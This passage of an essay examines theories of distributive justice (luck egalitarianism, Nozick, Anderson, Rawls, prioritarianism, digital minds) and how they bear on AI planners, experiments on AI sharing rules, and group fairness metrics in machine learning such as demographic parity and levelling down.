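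The best reply is Arneson's distinction between a principle and the policies that carry it out. If finding out who is responsible would be too expensive or too demeaning, a luck egalitarian has good reason not to investigate. An AI planner with detailed records of people's choices might make the investigation cheaper, but people could find it just as insulting.

A desert theorist thinks people should be exactly as well off as they deserve, so equality between two people can be bad if one of them deserves more. A common objection is that even the ability to make an effort depends on genes and upbringing, which nobody deserves. Desert theorists can reply by judging people against what we could reasonably expect of them. Arneson suggests something similar when he favours those who have done as well as they could "with the cards that fate has dealt them". A planner would then have to estimate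 what each person could have done, which is much harder than recording what they did.

### Wilt Chamberlain's quarter of a million

Robert Nozick rejected all these patterns in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his entitlement theory, people have a right to whatever they acquired justly or received through voluntary transfers, and past injustices should be corrected. If Carl got his advantages this way, a planner that moves everyone from P to Q may wrong him, however much Amir gains.

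Nozick's best-known argument starts from any distribution the reader considers just, such as equal shares. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. Over the season a million people pay, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. Nozick asks how the new distribution can be unjust if the old one was just and people paid him freely. To preserve the old pattern, the state would have to ban such payments or keep taking the money back.

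One reply to the Chamberlain example is that a just share of money may come with a duty to pay tax on how it is used. Another is that the fans agreed to the ticket price, but not to the effects of many such fortunes building up. Their children, who agreed to nothing, may grow up with fewer opportunities as a result. A prioritarian also doesn't need to restore the original distribution exactly, and can support a tax on part of Chamberlain's income that leaves him rich and his fans free to pay him.

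Nozick can still ask what gives the state a right to any of the money. If each fan owned the 25 cents, somebody else's greater need isn't enough to establish that right. But his theory doesn't justify every existing fortune, because rectifying past theft and conquest could require large transfers. A planner that followed his theory wouldn't need data on wellbeing, but it would need a reliable history of who owned what and how they got it.

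### Living as equals

Anderson thinks the point of equality is to end oppression, so that people can deal with one another as equals. Her example is the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against racially segregated schools, which cited studies suggesting that segregation made Black pupils feel inferior and so harmed their learning. Anderson argues that segregation would have been wrong even if the pupils had been strong enough to suffer no harm, because it branded them as inferior. She also accepts that a state could separate pupils by race during an epidemic if the virus could kill one group but gave the other only a cold.

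The same separation can therefore be right or wrong depending on the reasons for it. A social welfare function scores only outcomes, so it can't express this principle. A developer who agrees with Anderson would have to choose what a system should maximise and also restrict the grounds on which it may act.

Arneson replies that relationships matter because of what they do for people's lives. If perfectly equal relationships left people with avoidably miserable lives, he would accept some inequality to make those lives better. He also thinks Anderson cares too little about what happens once everyone has the capabilities they need to live as equals. If a tax policy had to favour either people just above that threshold or people far above it, Arneson would favour those just above it. Anderson answers that great wealth is a problem when it buys political influence, and that taxes should burden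 people roughly equally, which supports higher rates for the rich. But she sees no further reason to worry about the gap between her own family's wealth and Bill Gates's.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Democratic Egalitarianism versus Luck Egalitarianism*, argues that many of Anderson's criticisms apply to her own view, and that luck egalitarians can accept much of what she says. One can care about both relationships and shares. The segregation case is a good argument for a constraint on reasons, but it doesn't show that distribution is unimportant once the constraint is met.

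### Does Rawls's theory apply to AI?

Rawls meant his principles for what he called the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law and economy. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI is now part of this structure, because algorithms influence who gets bail, welfare payments, public housing, loans and jobs.

Gabriel gives two reasons why principles of justice apply to some AI systems. These systems profoundly affect people's prospects, and they can either limit or worsen the inequalities that build up over many separate transactions. For example, if a credit-scoring system labels someone a risk, the lender may charge them more for a loan, which makes them more likely to default. If such inequalities grow unchecked, some people end up so badly off that they have to accept whatever terms the powerful offer.

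In these areas, organisations would have to meet four demands:

- They must justify their systems in terms that people with different moral beliefs could accept, so private goals are not enough. They must also test the systems and explain in plain language how they perform.
- The systems must respect basic liberties, which rules out biased administration and perhaps invasive surveillance.
- They should help to offset disadvantages such as those linked to race, sex and class, instead of just ignoring these characteristics.
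- They should make the worst off as well off as possible compared with other designs. A system that helps them a little falls short if another would help them more.

Gabriel acknowledges that treating individuals consistently can conflict with producing similar outcomes for different groups. He is also less sure how far the argument extends beyond society's main institutions, for instance to search engines and recommendation systems.

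Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, draws up similar guidelines and finds practical difficulties. It is hard to identify the least advantaged, and harder to estimate how a system affects them. Rawls had liberal democracies in mind, but private companies run chatbots and social networks in many countries at once. Scholars also disagree about whether companies belong to the basic structure. Westerstrand thinks they do, and concludes that an unbiased lending system would still violate the difference principle if it mainly benefited the bank's shareholders.

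That verdict may be premature, because the difference principle applies to institutions as a whole. Suppose one lending system leaves the worst off at 25, while a more profitable one leaves them at 20 but generates enough tax revenue to raise them to 30 through transfers. The worst off would then do better under the system that looks less fair. Gabriel replies to such arguments that transfers can't always repair the harm a system does, especially to people's self-respect. This is a good reason to consider a system's design as well as the tax revenue it generates, but we can't judge the design without taking that revenue into account.

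### Borders, lifetimes and animals

Rawls's theory concerns the members of one society, but prioritarians and utilitarians have no obvious reason to exclude foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that states nevertheless treat their own citizens more generously than foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more. A planner that counts only citizens may ignore the worst-off people its decisions affect.

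It also matters whether the planner looks at people's whole lives or at how they are doing now. Suppose Dora spent the first half of her life at 90 and is now at 10, for an average of 50, while Emil has been at 40 throughout. A planner that gives priority to people with worse lives helps Emil, while one that gives priority to people who are badly off now helps Dora. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Arneson both apply priority to lifetimes, which fits the idea that a good period can make up for a bad one. But if Dora is in severe pain, it seems callous to tell her that she has already had her share of happiness.

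The encyclopedia's account leaves out animals, which it acknowledges is a problem. If a mouse's life contains less wellbeing than almost any human life, giving strong priority to the worse off would put mice ahead of nearly all humans. One way to avoid this is to give less weight to the interests of beings with lower moral status. Shulman and Bostrom attribute such a view to the philosopher Shelly Kagan, but point out that it could also allow some beings to count for more than humans.

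### When the number of people varies

When a choice affects how many people will ever live, the utilitarian rule implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The prioritarian sum has the same implication, but the larger population doesn't need to be as large. For example, if zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad, ten people at 100 have a total well-being of 1,000, and 900 people at 1 have a total of 900. The utilitarian rule therefore favors the ten, but a prioritarian sum can favor the 900 because it gives less weight to gains for people who are already well off.

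| Rule | 10 people at 100 | 900 people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 1,000 | 900 |
| Sum of square roots | 100 | 900 |
| Average wellbeing | 100 | 1 |
| Average square root | 10 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots, critical level 4 | 80 | −900 |

The larger population has less total wellbeing, but its sum of square roots is nine times as high because each unit of wellbeing goes to someone who has very little. The priority view is more attractive when lives are miserable, because it takes more slightly bad lives to be worse than a given number of extremely miserable ones than under utilitarianism.

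Average rules avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but they can count added suffering as an improvement. If everyone is at −100, for example, adding people at −50 raises the average. A critical-level rule counts a new life as an improvement only if its well-being is above some positive level. In the table, this level is 4 and well-being is counted by its square root, so each person at 1 contributes √1 − √4, or −1. If we use the same level without square roots, adding ten people at 2 lowers the score by 20, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 14. Under that rule, it would be better to create one life of suffering than ten lives worth living.

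A developer can run into this kind of problem without meaning to take a view on future generations. With γ at 2, the isoelastic formula gives each person a score of −1/w, which is negative for everyone with positive wellbeing. Policy P scores −0.135 for Amir, Beth and Carl, but −0.035 if Amir leaves. This is harmless if the group is fixed, but a planner that runs a service and counts only its current users can raise its score by driving Amir away. Average wellbeing has the same flaw as a measure, since it rises from 50 to 70 when he leaves.

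Parfit suggested using the priority view only when the number of people stays the same. This limit avoids these results but gives the planner no guidance when its choices affect who will exist.

### Utility monsters and digital minds

Nozick imagined a utility monster, which gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it, so utilitarianism seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that AI could make something similar possible, assuming that suitably designed digital minds could be conscious and matter morally. Such minds might run thousands of times faster than human brains, cost much less to keep alive, and feel pleasures more intense or longer-lasting than ours. They could copy themselves in moments. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing.

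A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this argument confuses a single being that benefits enormously with a large population whose benefits add up. The rules do treat these cases differently. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each unit would give a human 1 unit of wellbeing or a digital mind 100. The table shows how many of the 100 resource units the human receives.

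| Rule | One human, one digital mind | One human, 999 digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 |
| Priority, γ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Priority, γ = 1 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Equal shares of resources | 50 | 0.1 |
| Priority, γ = 2 | 90.9 | 0.99 |
| Leximin | 99.0 | 9.1 |

Mild priority protects the human very little, because the digital mind gets so much more wellbeing from the same resources. The human gets more than an equal share only when the priority parameter γ is above 1. Equal shares protect the human well against a single utility monster, but not against many. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if fast-copying digital minds had an equal claim to a basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive.

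Entitlement theorists can argue that humans don't have to give up what they own. But Shulman and Bostrom note that public benefits, equal votes and the freedom to reproduce would cause conflict even if nobody's property were taken. Humans could claim a privilege for their species, though people have used similar claims to justify oppressing one another and abusing animals.

Another response is not to create such minds. If morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people, we have no duty to create these minds, and we have a reason not to if they would harm those who already exist. Taken strictly, however, this view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

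Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise, such as giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth. The agreement would be hard to maintain once digital minds vastly outnumber humans. One safeguard would be to require anyone who copies themselves to share their vote with the copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such limits by asking whether we would accept them for humans who could duplicate themselves.

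## What do people choose when asked how an AI should share?

Philosophers mostly test distributive rules against their own reactions to cases. Since the 1980s, experimenters have asked volunteers to make similar choices, often with real money at stake, and some have recently asked how an AI system should share.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four players who earned money by harvesting trees, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. In most of the studies, the researchers told participants that the other three players were people, but they were bots.

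An AI assistant would also harvest trees for some of the players, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. It could collect as many trees as possible by working in the dense fields, or it could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Weidinger and colleagues call the second principle prioritarian, but they define it as raising the lowest outcome in the group, so it is closer to maximin. Some participants, selected at random, chose from behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which field was theirs, while the control group chose already knowing their field.

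Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, report that almost 75% of participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. They put the control group's figure at almost 25%, but also describe it as about half the veiled group's, which would be closer to 37%. People who knew their position tended to choose whichever principle benefited them.

| Study | Participants | What was new | Odds ratio |
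|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants moved a figure around a field in real time | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect |

The odds ratio measures how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. A rise from 25% to 75% gives a ratio of 9, and a rise from 50% to 72% gives about 2.6. The effect was much smaller in studies 2 and 3, which had the most participants and followed plans registered in advance, so the first study's estimate is probably too high.

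In study 5, participants still saw charts of the outcomes, but not the words "most disadvantaged". Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to start reasoning morally. Participants may also have taken the words as a hint about which answer would look kinder.

After the harvest, the researchers randomly gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose in another, hypothetical round. They were most interested in people whose first choice had helped them but no longer would. In study 2, among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now had a good field, 66% of the veiled group kept their principle, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a poor field, only 29% of the veiled group and 33% of the control group kept theirs.

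Weidinger and colleagues see this as support for Rawls's prediction that people will still endorse a principle chosen behind the veil once they know their position. But part of the difference may simply reflect who chose the principle in the first place. Control participants with poor fields had a selfish reason to choose help for the disadvantaged, so many of them may never have believed in the principle. Participants behind the veil didn't know which choice would benefit them, so those who chose it probably included more people who believed in it. They also gave up nothing by keeping it, because the second round was hypothetical.

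### Caution or fairness?

Because a cautious person might choose to help the worst off only as insurance against getting a poor field, Weidinger and colleagues measured how well attitudes to risk and other factors predicted choices behind the veil. In study 1, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation, and political views explained 2.5% on a liberal-conservative scale and 1.0% on a left-right scale. Mentions of fairness or equality in people's explanations of their choice accounted for 51.2%.

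The researchers conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and doesn't just test their caution. The 51.2% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to call the choice fair. In study 4, participants knew the other players were bots, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the disadvantaged. Self-protection explains this result better than concern for others does.

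An earlier experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, is better evidence that caution isn't the whole explanation. People behind a veil of ignorance gave more priority to the worst-off position when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves.

### A floor under incomes

The participants in the harvesting game had to choose between the largest total and help for the worst off. When people have an option in between, they often take it. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) describe experiments in the United States, Canada and communist Poland, in which groups of five students chose one of four principles for distributing income:

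- make the lowest income as high as possible;
- make the average income as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In the basic version, a group that agreed unanimously on a principle got a set of incomes that fitted it. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of those incomes and paid them in proportion to it. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about 78% chose to maximise the average income with a floor. Ten groups chose to maximise the average without a floor, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income.

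The students' discussions suggest why. Many didn't want anyone to go hungry, but worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work and disliked the idea of a limit on their own earnings. They agreed less about the size of the floor, which averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American sites, but $19,700 in Poland.

The floor principle had an advantage over the other principles because each group could choose how high to set the floor. A very low floor gives the same result as maximising the average, and the highest possible floor gives the same result as maximin. People who wanted a little protection for the poor and people who wanted a lot could therefore support the same principle.

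Frohlich and Oppenheimer regard the result as a defeat for both Rawls and Harsanyi. It damages Harsanyi less than it seems to, because he wanted to maximise average utility, not average income. Money usually does more for people who have little, so a utilitarian could also vote for an income floor. Rawls could reply that he was writing about people's prospects over a whole life, and that a few dollars are a poor substitute for those. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the stakes feel higher, for instance by giving some students a $40 credit and asking them to choose how to distribute losses from it, but they accept that this falls far short of lifetime income.

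In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of the 33 AI groups, 29 chose the floor, compared with 23 of the 34 human groups in the version being replicated. However, the agents' choices changed with the underlying model and the language of the instructions.

### Adding or multiplying

A floor is one compromise between the total and the minimum, and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's gains, is another. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked adults in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts in dollars:

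| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum and the third has the largest product. When the two rules disagreed like this, most people chose the proposal with the largest product. With charts to help them, they chose it in 67% to 76% of responses, and chose the one with the largest sum in 11% to 18%. With numbers alone, the figures were 54% and 17%. One chart showed the sum as an area, but people who saw only that chart still favoured the product. They also preferred the product to maximin and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

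These results count against simply adding up dollars or days of waiting, but they don't show that people reject utilitarianism. A group that saves 101 dollars may not benefit twice as much as a group that saves 51, so the third proposal could produce the most wellbeing. Participants were also asked for a compromise, which suggests that every group should get something. The results also don't single out the product among prioritarian formulas, because in the example the sum of square roots is also higher for the third proposal, at 21.4 compared with 21.1.

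Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models. GPT-4, a 2023 model and the best performer they tested, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the simpler set of scenarios, when both rules recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 picked it no more often than chance in three of the four versions of the task, so it probably did not use either rule to reach its answers.

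People seem to treat harms in a similar way. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* describes an experiment in which participants divided harm between one person and a group. They usually accepted more total harm to keep the one person from suffering a disproportionate amount.

### A sharing rule that wins votes

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students worried that sharing would weaken incentives. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) studied a game in which sharing can have that effect. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

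The researchers compared three established rules. Strict equality gives everyone the same share. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that each player contributed, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10.

Suppose one player has 10 coins and the others have 2 each, and everybody contributes everything except one of the poorer players, who contributes nothing. The fund then grows from 14 coins to 22.4, and the players receive:

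| Rule | Player with 10 coins | Each poorer contributor | Free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Strict equality rewards free riders, and people who played under it contributed less as the rounds went on. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the rich player's advantage. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players learned to contribute more, but the rich player did not, because they got back only 7.5 coins after putting 10 in the fund.

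Koster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for a more popular rule. They trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The researchers used the new data to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

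The rule that emerged is mostly liberal egalitarian, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. It resembles Dworkin's view that shares should depend on people's choices but not on the advantages they started with.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict equality | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
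| Rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Koster and colleagues found that these referees rewarded poorer players too little for contributing generously. The rule trained on self-interested players favoured poorer players too much. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid out mainly to the poorer ones, so the rich player stopped contributing and everyone was worse off.

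The learned rule did not win when the starting amounts were most unequal. It received 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, and the difference was not reliable. Fairness was also not the only reason for its popularity. According to *Deep mechanism design*, when all players started with 10 coins, the AI system overpaid contributors, presumably to help them learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

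Players knew how many coins they had when they voted, so their votes reflected self-interest as well as any concern for fairness. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. It could take a great deal from one player to give the other three slightly more, even if that player was already the worst off. The researchers suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective.

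### Does it matter how people got what they have?

The players in Koster's game got their coins by luck but chose how much to contribute. A study of more than 65,000 people in 60 countries suggests that people in many places care about this difference. The presentation *Fairness across the world* (2020) describes the study's design, in which two workers did a job and one earned 6 dollars while the other earned nothing. A person with no stake in the outcome then decided whether to redistribute the money. The inequality came from luck in one version and from merit in another, and in a third version redistribution had a cost.

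*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) found that people's willingness to accept an inequality depended much more on its source than on the cost of redistribution. Countries differed mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The view that merit justifies inequality but luck does not is most common in the West, while many people elsewhere accept both kinds of inequality or neither. Norway and China were at opposite ends of the range, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*.

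A formula based only on wellbeing levels can't reflect these views, because it gives two people at the same level the same priority however they got there. A planner that took luck and merit into account would please people in some countries more than others.

### Are these choices evidence about what is just?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think choices can be evidence about justice if people make them impartially. Rawls and Harsanyi reasoned from similar thought experiments to opposite conclusions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer blame this disagreement on the method, since one person thinking alone can't set aside all their own interests or fully appreciate other people's values. They think a better model is the custom of letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a slice, which gives the cutter a reason to be fair.

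They also checked whether the students' backgrounds could explain the results. Polish and North American students differed in age, ambitions and attitudes to risk. Yet under the same basic conditions, 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a floor.

The standard objection is that we can't infer what people ought to choose from what they do choose. Deck and colleagues raise it against researchers who treat agreement with human opinion as proof that an AI system is ethical. If most participants had told the assistant to help the tallest player, we would suspect a fault in the experiment, not conclude that height matters morally. The disagreement between countries also makes it harder to claim, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer do, that people share a moral sense.

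The best reply is that philosophers already rely on this sort of evidence. Temkin's story about hiding a $20 bill for his unluckier daughter is persuasive only if readers share his reaction. If one philosopher's reaction counts, the reactions of thousands of others should too. Experiments can also show that a reaction is rarer than philosophers assume, or that it depends on the wording of the question.

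This reply gives people's choices the same standing as philosophers' intuitions, but intuitions still have to hold up against objections. Participants in study 1 of the harvesting game spent an average of 11 minutes on it and heard no objections to either principle. Experiments with a veil also make a moral assumption they can't test, that a fair choice is one people make without knowing their own position. Nozick, for example, would say that facts about who earned what determine a just distribution, and that the veil hides those facts.

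The experiments provide more direct evidence about which rules people would accept, which matters when a developer chooses a rule for millions of users. But Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus that experiments like theirs can't by themselves determine the principles for AI, and that choosing them requires democratically legitimate methods. In the meantime, a developer who wants to maximise total income with no floor, or to put the lowest income above everything else, should know that few of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose either principle when they could have a floor and a high average instead.

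## Do equal error rates across groups make a system just?

Developers of systems that approve loans or select patients for tests usually count a system as fair if certain rates match across groups, such as men and women. They seldom write down a social welfare function. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the most common group fairness measures.

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. Its model sorts applicants into strong, middle and weak bands. In both groups, 90% of the strong band, 50% of the middle band and 10% of the weak band would repay. Group A has 50 strong applicants, 30 middle and 20 weak, while group B has 20 strong, 30 middle and 50 weak. The bank lends only to the strong band.

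| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 62 | 38 |
| Approved | 50 | 20 |
| Approved and repay | 45 | 18 |
| Approved and default | 5 | 2 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share of repayers approved | 73% | 47% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 13% | 3% |
| Share of approved who repay | 90% | 90% |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, but the bank's rates differ by 30 percentage points. The bank also fails equalised odds, which requires equal error rates, because it doesn't approve the same share of repayers in each group and the same share of defaulters. But its scores are calibrated, so people with the same score repay equally often whichever group they belong to.

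If the bank equalized error rates, approval would indicate different risks in the two groups, because group B has fewer repayers and more defaulters. Suppose it approved half the repayers and a tenth of the defaulters in each group. It would then lend to 31 repayers and about 4 defaulters in group A, and to 19 repayers and about 6 defaulters in group B. Of the approved applicants, 89% would repay in group A but only 75% in group B. The selection rates would also differ, at 35% and 25%. With equal error rates, approved applicants can be equally reliable in both groups only if the groups repay at the same rate or the bank never lends to a defaulter. In the second case, selection rates would still be unequal. Baumann credits the general proofs to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova.

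### What is a loan worth to the borrower?

All these measures count people without including how a decision affects them. Suppose a repaid loan adds 10 units to the borrower's wellbeing and a default subtracts 20. On average, a loan then raises a strong applicant's wellbeing by 7 units, but lowers a middling applicant's by 5 and a weak applicant's by 17.

The bank can equalise selection rates by cutting group A to 20 loans, by raising group B to 50, or by giving both groups 35. Another option, which doesn't equalise them, is to offer the 30 middling applicants in group B cheaper loans with debt advice. This would raise their repayment rate to 80% and make each loan worth 4 units to them. To pay for this, the bank would make 20 fewer loans to group A.

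| Policy | Loans to A | Loans to B | Average gain in A | Average gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50 | 20 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Cut A | 20 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Meet halfway | 35 | 35 | 2.45 | 0.65 |
| Raise B | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Supported loans | 30 | 50 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

None of the three policies with equal selection rates makes group B better off than it is now, and two make it worse off. Supported loans nearly double group B's gain, yet they are unfair to group A by the standard of demographic parity.

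A group's selection rate is a crude measure of benefit. It equals the group's average benefit if every approval is worth 1 and every rejection 0, as Wilms and Heitz (2026) explain in *Fairness vs Performance*. The approval rate among people who would repay is the same average, taken over only those people. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) likewise derives demographic parity and equalised odds as special cases of a measure of benefit. A developer can replace the ones and zeros with four better estimates for each group: the effects of approval and of rejection on someone who would repay, and the same two effects on someone who would default.

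### Patterns of justice

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) takes the average benefit to each group and offers several rules, or patterns of justice, for distributing it. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) uses the same four patterns. If V_A and V_B are the average gains, they can be written as follows:

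- Egalitarian: V_A = V_B, or failing that, make the gap |V_A − V_B| as small as possible.
- Maximin: make the smaller of V_A and V_B as large as possible.
- Prioritarian: maximise k × (the smaller gain) + (the larger gain), with k above 1.
- Sufficientarian: V_A ≥ t and V_B ≥ t, for some threshold t.

The egalitarian rule favors "Cut A", the only policy with no gap between the groups, although supported loans would be better for both. Maximin favors supported loans because the smaller of the two groups' gains is 2.1, the highest of any policy. The prioritarian rule also favors supported loans if k is above about 1.3. With a lower k, it favors the current policy, which has the largest total gain. With a sufficiency threshold of 2, only supported loans pass. With a threshold of 1, the current policy and "Cut A" also pass, so the bank needs another reason to choose among the three.

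These gains don't include how well off people were before they applied. Suppose group A starts at an average wellbeing of 50 and group B at 30. The bank can account for this by adding each group's starting level to all four of its figures. "Cut A" now leaves a gap of 20, while supported loans leave 52.1 and 32.6, a gap of 19.5. Under the egalitarian rule, the bank would therefore switch to supported loans.

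Equal group averages can also hide large inequalities within each group, and whether the averages are equal depends on which groups the developer compares. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that researchers connected group measures to egalitarianism only after the fact. It instead states the egalitarian criterion for individuals, which is that all equally deserving people should have the same utility.

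### Levelling down in machine learning

"Cut A" is a case of levelling down, the problem that Parfit raised for egalitarians. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common methods for making AI systems fair routinely level down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can catch more of the missed cases by reclassifying some Black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk, though this also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when further false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without catching any more among Black patients.

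This can happen without anyone intending it. A parity constraint limits only the gap between groups, so a system satisfies demographic parity whether it approves everyone or no one. Developers usually choose the most accurate system that meets the constraint. Changing the model's least certain decisions loses the least accuracy, and those decisions occur in both groups. Improving results for only the worse-served group would mean changing decisions that are more certain.

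Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular software toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The software closed the gaps between groups partly by improving results for the worse-served group and partly by worsening them for the other. The researchers acknowledge that these examples don't settle whether the losses were necessary. They also complain that developers usually report only the gap, which hides who was made worse off.

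Their remedy is a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach a certain selection rate, or a certain share of cancers caught, instead of requiring equal rates. Lowering one group's rate doesn't help satisfy this constraint. They tested it on census data, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Ordinary demographic parity raised the rate of positive predictions for women and lowered it for men. A minimum rate constraint raised women's rate to the same level as demographic parity had, but left men's rate unchanged. Reaching full parity this way reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did.

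This is a clear improvement for cancer screening, where catching one patient's tumour needn't mean missing another's. It helps less when a bank has a fixed number of loans to give, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that one group may have to lose to help another. A minimum rate also still counts approvals, so if our bank had to approve half of each group, it could comply by choosing "Raise B", which harms group B.

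### Can a stricter constraint hurt everyone?

Hu and Chen (2019) had already proved a more general result in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. They studied a classifier that draws a boundary between people it approves and people it rejects. The developer sets a tolerance, ε, for the disparity between two groups, and a smaller ε is stricter. They measured each group's welfare by the share of its members that the classifier approved.

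As a fairness standard tightens, the classifier's decision boundary moves, and some people gain a favorable classification while others lose one. Hu and Chen proved that a stricter standard can leave both groups worse off and make the classifier fit the data less well. A developer who always prefers the "fairer" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, which rules out choosing an option that is worse for both groups. On census data, the groups' welfare rose and fell unevenly as the standard tightened.

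Stricter fairness standards can hurt everyone, partly because exact parity is hard to optimise and developers often constrain a proxy instead. Hu and Chen's proxy measures how group membership is related to people's distance from the decision boundary. Those distances can change without changing any decision, so measured fairness can improve while nobody's outcome does. Hu and Chen's result doesn't establish how often stricter standards hurt everyone.

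Closing a gap in benefits instead of approvals doesn't remove the problem. Wilms and Heitz simulated a decision that benefits some people and harms others, like a treatment that saves sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. With no fairness constraint, the best policy for the decision-maker was to treat anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of being sick. As they narrowed the permitted gap in average benefit between two groups, the best policy was to raise the cutoff to 42% for one group, which spared people whom treatment would probably harm. For the other group, which was benefiting more, the best policy was to treat everyone, including people who were almost certainly healthy. When the permitted gap was narrower still, the best policy was to withhold treatment from the members of that group who were most likely to be sick.

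This is an extreme form of levelling down, and the egalitarian score causes it. A maximin or prioritarian score would give no reason to harm the second group, because harming it doesn't help the first.

### Housing advertisements and other recent tests

The best evidence from a system in use concerns Meta, which settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice in 2022 and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. Its new system adjusts bids in the auctions that decide which ads people see, so that each sex and racial group's share of an ad's views is close to its share of all ad views among the eligible audience.

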